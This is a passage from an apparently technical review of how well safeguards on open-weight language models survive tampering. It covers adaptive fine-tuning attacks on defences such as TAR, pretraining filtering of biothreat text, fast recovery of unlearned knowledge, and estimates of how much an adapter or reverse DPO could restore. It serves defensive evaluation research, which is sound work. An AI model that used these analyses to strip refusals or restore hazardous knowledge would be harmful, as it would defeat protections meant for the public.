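The most serious objection to these tests is that a real attacker would adapt to the defence. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences against malicious fine-tuning and found that researchers had tested them mostly against a fixed SFT attacker, who neither knows how the defence works nor changes the training objective in response. They argue that results against such an attacker are "best-case estimates, not … evidence of security".

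They divide the defences into two groups. Some, including TAR, are meant to keep harmful training from making progress. Others let it succeed but make the model lose its general abilities in the process. Both kinds protect only a region around the released weights or along the path the designers expected an attacker to take. The harmful ability remains in the model, and an attacker may be able to reach it by a different path.

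To test the argument, Zloczower and colleagues applied a single adaptive attack to six defences, without tuning it for each one. They tested five of the defences on versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, and the sixth on a model released by the defence's developers. The share of harmful responses rose for every defended model, by between 20 and 74 percentage points on average over three runs. Average scores on four general benchmarks changed little, except for a large improvement in the model with the sixth defence. The attack was less reliable on one version of Qwen3-8B, where the rise averaged 24 points but varied by more than that between runs. A second adaptive attack, based on a different idea, also broke the only defence they report trying it on.

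These results do not show how much of the damage came from adapting to the defence. The main comparison tests each defended model before and after the adaptive attack, but does not include an ordinary attack. Two of the six defences, Booster and SDD, also failed in TamperBench, where the attacks were ordinary SFT with well-chosen settings. A more thorough search for settings may have been enough to break those two defences without adapting the attack to them.

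A fixed attacker can be weak for two reasons. The first is poor settings, which TamperBench largely addresses with its 40 trials. TamperTest does not search for better settings. The second is that the attacker always pursues the same objective, which neither framework addresses. Adding reverse DPO and ORPO would bring more variety, but an attack that applies the same objective to every model would still not be adaptive in Zloczower and colleagues' sense.

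The objection weakens results that favour a defence much more than results that count against it. If a defence fails against a fixed SFT attacker, a cleverer attacker will do at least as well, so TamperBench's evidence against most of the defences stands. TAR lowered the highest StrongREJECT score by 0.12, but this result is less secure because the attacks took no account of how TAR works. Zloczower and colleagues expect their approach to work on TAR too, but TAR was not among the six defences they tested.

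## Models that never learned the hazardous material

An attack that removes a model's refusals gives the attacker only what the model already knows. If the model never learned the hazardous material, the attacker also has to supply it, which is harder. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested models whose training data had been filtered to remove text about biological threats before training began. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, which the paper reports is more than ten times what existing methods achieve when they suppress knowledge after training.

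These models had no refusal training, so the study measures knowledge alone.

### How the filter worked

A language model extracted 6,178 scientific terms from 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects. The filter sent any document containing at least two of these terms to a small classifier, which judged whether the text contained the unwanted knowledge. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed the term check and skipped the classifier, so filtering took little computation. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation for training.

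The list flagged about 98% of the relevant documents in a varied test set, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase with more scientific and instructional text. Their weak filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier in the final phase, where it discarded 4.96% of documents.

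The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, so the models are weak by current standards. Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so a developer with an existing model would have to pay to train a new one.

### What the filtered models knew

WMDP turned out to be a poor measure of knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 biosecurity questions correctly without being shown the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model is never shown the four options together. Instead, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and take the most probable as its choice.

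| Model | Multiple choice, without the 405 questions | Options scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |

Guessing scores 25% on both biosecurity tests. The filtered models scored about 25% when the options were separate and well above that on multiple choice, so they may still have been using clues in the options. The filter also removed practice with multiple-choice questions, but that does not fully explain the lower scores. After extra training on nearly 100,000 documents with such questions, both the unfiltered model and the one with the weak filter gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points.

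General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves general ability.

### How long the protection lasted

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on papers about the missing subject, about 305 million tokens in total. They ran two full-parameter attacks and two LoRA attacks, but their charts show only the mean and spread across all four, so the results don't show whether an adapter restores missing knowledge as well as full-parameter training does. The two methods may differ, since LoRA broke TAR's biosecurity safeguard more easily than most full-parameter attacks did.

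The longest attack lasted 10,000 steps, but this was not a point at which the protection failed. Most earlier tests of safeguards on biological knowledge used 1,600 steps or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking (Representation Rerouting) to their unfiltered model, both alone and combined with latent adversarial training. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning better than either version. Ordinary training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biosecurity scores.

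Filtering was less effective against an attack that changed the model's activations instead of its weights. The attack raised scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were evaluated separately. The researchers suspect that it improved the models' test-taking more than their knowledge.

They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, since WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins for the real material. It is unknown how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be. The data in these attacks also came from the same collection of papers as the filter's list of terms. A real developer would have to decide what counts as hazardous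 without a benchmark that defines it.

Newer work suggests that developers could do more than filter the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, using steps that raise the model's loss instead of lowering it. Their model, with 1 billion parameters, needed over 20 times as much medical text in fine-tuning as a model with filtering alone before it could predict new medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Medical text is a stand-in for hazardous material here, and predicting it well is not the same as answering expert questions.

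O'Brien and colleagues had less success when they added false biological information to the final phase of training, hoping to make the true information harder to learn. The false information slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the filtered models' scores on other tests, perhaps because text that merely sounded biological helped them guess.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

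Unlearning starts with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each, for a total of 65 models including a public TAR model. They then tried to recover the biosecurity knowledge that the methods were meant to remove, using five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or activations.

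To choose the best version from each method, they gave every model an unlearning score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{(K - K') - (U - U')}{K - K_{\text{guess}}}$$

$K$ is the original model's accuracy on the WMDP questions and $K'$ the unlearned model's. $U$ and $U'$ are the two models' general abilities, an average in which conversation counts for half and two knowledge and reasoning tests for a quarter each. $K_{\text{guess}}$ is the accuracy of guessing, 0.25. A model that falls to guessing on the hazardous questions and loses nothing else scores 1. Representation Rerouting lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26 and general ability by only 0.01, so its score is

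$$\frac{0.44 - 0.01}{0.45} \approx 0.96$$

TAR lowered accuracy almost as far, by 0.42, but general ability fell by 0.38, which leaves a score of 0.09.

| Method | What it trains the model to do | WMDP accuracy before attacks | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0 |
| GradDiff | Predict hazardous text badly and harmless text well | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
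| RMU | Disturb its activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | The same, while under simulated attack | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | Make its activations on hazardous text resemble noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Imitate a model that lacks the knowledge | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation Rerouting | Move activations on hazardous text at right angles to the originals | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
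| TAR | Resist simulated fine-tuning | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Remove activation patterns that hazardous text depends on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Prompt attacks recovered little knowledge from most of these models, so a developer who tested only with prompts could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering recovered more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning method except TAR, which resisted tampering but produced a model that had difficulty writing fluently.

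The recovery was very fast. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took 16 steps or fewer, though their appendix describes some with up to 50. The discrepancy matters little, because a single step of full-parameter training on general biology papers, chosen to leave out the hazardous subjects, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. One small update on such text cannot have taught the model the answers, so the unlearning must have left most of the knowledge in the weights.

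The comparison with filtering needs some care because Llama 3 8B Instruct knew far more biology than the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. Che and colleagues also used the full set of WMDP questions, including those a model can answer from clues, so some of the recovered points may reflect test-taking skill rather than knowledge. But a change this large after one step is hard to explain unless the model still had much of the knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they applied circuit breaking to their own unfiltered model.

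Che and colleagues used both LoRA and full-parameter attacks. When they grouped all their attacks by which models each one worked on, LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning had less in common than prompt attacks had with attacks on internal activations. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two fine-tuning methods was at least as strong as the best prompt attack. These results are a good reason for an evaluator to run both methods, and they contrast with the near-equal averages that Hossain and colleagues found for attacks on refusals.

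### What filtering does not prevent

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, which suggests combining the two defences. However, no model withstood being fine-tuned and then asked the questions with the abstract in the prompt.

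Filtering also seems to do little to protect refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from other researchers, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered model to fine-tuning attacks on its refusals, and prompts containing examples of harmful answers worked better on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because expert knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while being toxic or willing to comply doesn't require particular facts. The models had only 1.7 billion parameters, so this is still a hypothesis.

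If it is right, a filtered model would still depend on refusals for requests that need no expertise, such as writing harassing messages, and an attacker could remove those refusals as easily as from any other model. The same attack would also stop the model from refusing questions about biological weapons, but it would not add the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

### How much an adapter can learn

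Removing refusals takes very little training, so it is weak evidence of how much new material an adapter can hold. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), an early study of this question, compared LoRA with full-parameter training on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 instruction examples in one set of tests and about 20 billion tokens of plain text in the other. The plain-text tests are much closer to teaching a model a subject it has never seen. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), researchers agree that LoRA falls behind full-parameter training in settings like this, where the dataset is too large for the adapter to store.

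LoRA also disturbed the model's other abilities less. After 20 billion tokens of code, the best LoRA model scored 0.617 on tests of earlier abilities, and the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545. After training on mathematics, the two scored almost the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods learn the new task equally well, although very aggressive training can reverse this. Less forgetting would help an attacker who wants a knowledgeable model that still works.

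Thinking Machines, an AI company, found two conditions under which LoRA's disadvantage disappears. First, the adapter has to cover all the network's layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone learned less well, even with as many trainable weights. Second, the adapter needs enough capacity for the information in the training data. When capacity runs out, learning slows but does not stop.

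Thinking Machines gives rough figures for the second condition. A typical dataset contains at most about 1 bit of information per token, and earlier research found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. If $T$ is the number of distinct tokens in the data and $P$ the number of trainable weights, an adapter should be large enough when

$$2P \ge T$$

An attacker can meet the first condition by choice. Whether restoring missing knowledge meets the second depends on how much is missing. The 305 million tokens in the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues came from two passes through the same papers, or about 153 million distinct tokens. By the formula, an adapter would need about 76 million weights, roughly 1% of the model, which is not unusually large. Restoring everything the filter removed would be another matter. One version of the filter discarded only 0.94% of pretraining documents,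 those the classifier thought more likely than not to contain the unwanted knowledge. If they were of average length, they held about 4.7 billion tokens:

$$0.0094 \times 500 \text{ billion} = 4.7 \text{ billion}$$

An adapter would then need about 2.35 billion weights, a third of the model, and would lose most of its advantage over full-parameter training.

These estimates are crude. The formula counts what it takes to memorise a dataset word for word, which is more than a model needs to answer questions about it. But text on an unfamiliar subject is harder to predict than average, so it contains more than 1 bit per token for that model. Thinking Machines tested LoRA on following instructions, reasoning and reinforcement learning, but not on restoring missing facts. For an attack of the size O'Brien and colleagues ran, lack of suitable data therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the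 adapter's capacity, but nobody has confirmed this by comparing the two kinds of training on a filtered model.

### What reverse DPO could teach

The attacks on filtered models all train on text that contains the missing knowledge. Reverse DPO compares two responses, so it is largely limited to changing how a model chooses among responses it can already produce. The limit is not strict, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. The harmful answer in the earlier invented example began with a log-probability of −120, or about one chance in $10^{52}$. Raising that probability far enough for the model to write the answer unprompted would amount to teaching the model the answer.

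In reverse DPO, one part of the gradient pushes the model towards the words of the harmful answer, in the same direction as SFT, and the other pushes it away from the refusal. If the answer contains a fact the model lacks, reverse DPO therefore pushes the model towards the words that express that fact, as SFT does.

Reinforcement learning only reweights responses the model can already produce, because the model writes its own responses and receives a reward for each. Thinking Machines estimates that this provides about 1 bit of information per response, so training on 320,000 responses to mathematics problems provides less information than the smallest LoRA adapter can store. A preference label also provides at most 1 bit. But in reverse DPO, the attacker supplies the harmful answer as well as the label, and an answer of several hundred tokens can contain several hundred bits.

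Reverse DPO would still be an inefficient way to teach a model new material. Its loss can approach zero while both responses become less probable, as the earlier example of likelihood displacement showed, so the model may learn nothing from the answer. This seems especially likely when the model lacks the knowledge, because making a familiar refusal less probable is easier than learning unfamiliar facts. ORPO avoids this problem because its loss includes the full SFT term, so it should be able to teach whatever SFT can.

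Preference training can be better suited to teaching facts when the paired responses differ mainly in the facts they state. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a version of DPO for replacing outdated facts. The preferred response states the new fact, and the dispreferred one is the model's current answer, which the method regularly updates during training. The method generates each token of that answer from the preceding tokens of the new one, so that the two differ mainly where the facts do. In reverse DPO, the dispreferred response is a refusal, which differs from the harmful answer in almost every word, so a model can learn to tell them apart without learning any facts. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also uses preference data to update a model's knowledge.

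Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Che and colleagues describe an attack that uses preference training. Yi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used reverse DPO, but they measured refusals and general ability. None of the four studies therefore measures how much missing knowledge reverse DPO can restore.

A suitable experiment would start with a filtered model, train it to refuse, and attack copies of it with SFT, reverse DPO and ORPO using the same answers. The test questions would have to cover facts from those answers in new wording, and the scoring would have to check whether responses were correct. The usual StrongREJECT score would not be enough, because it rates how specific and convincing a response is, and a model that never refuses but lacks the knowledge could score well by making things up. For their tests of refusals, O'Brien and colleagues replaced StrongREJECT's rating for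 convincingness with one for correctness.
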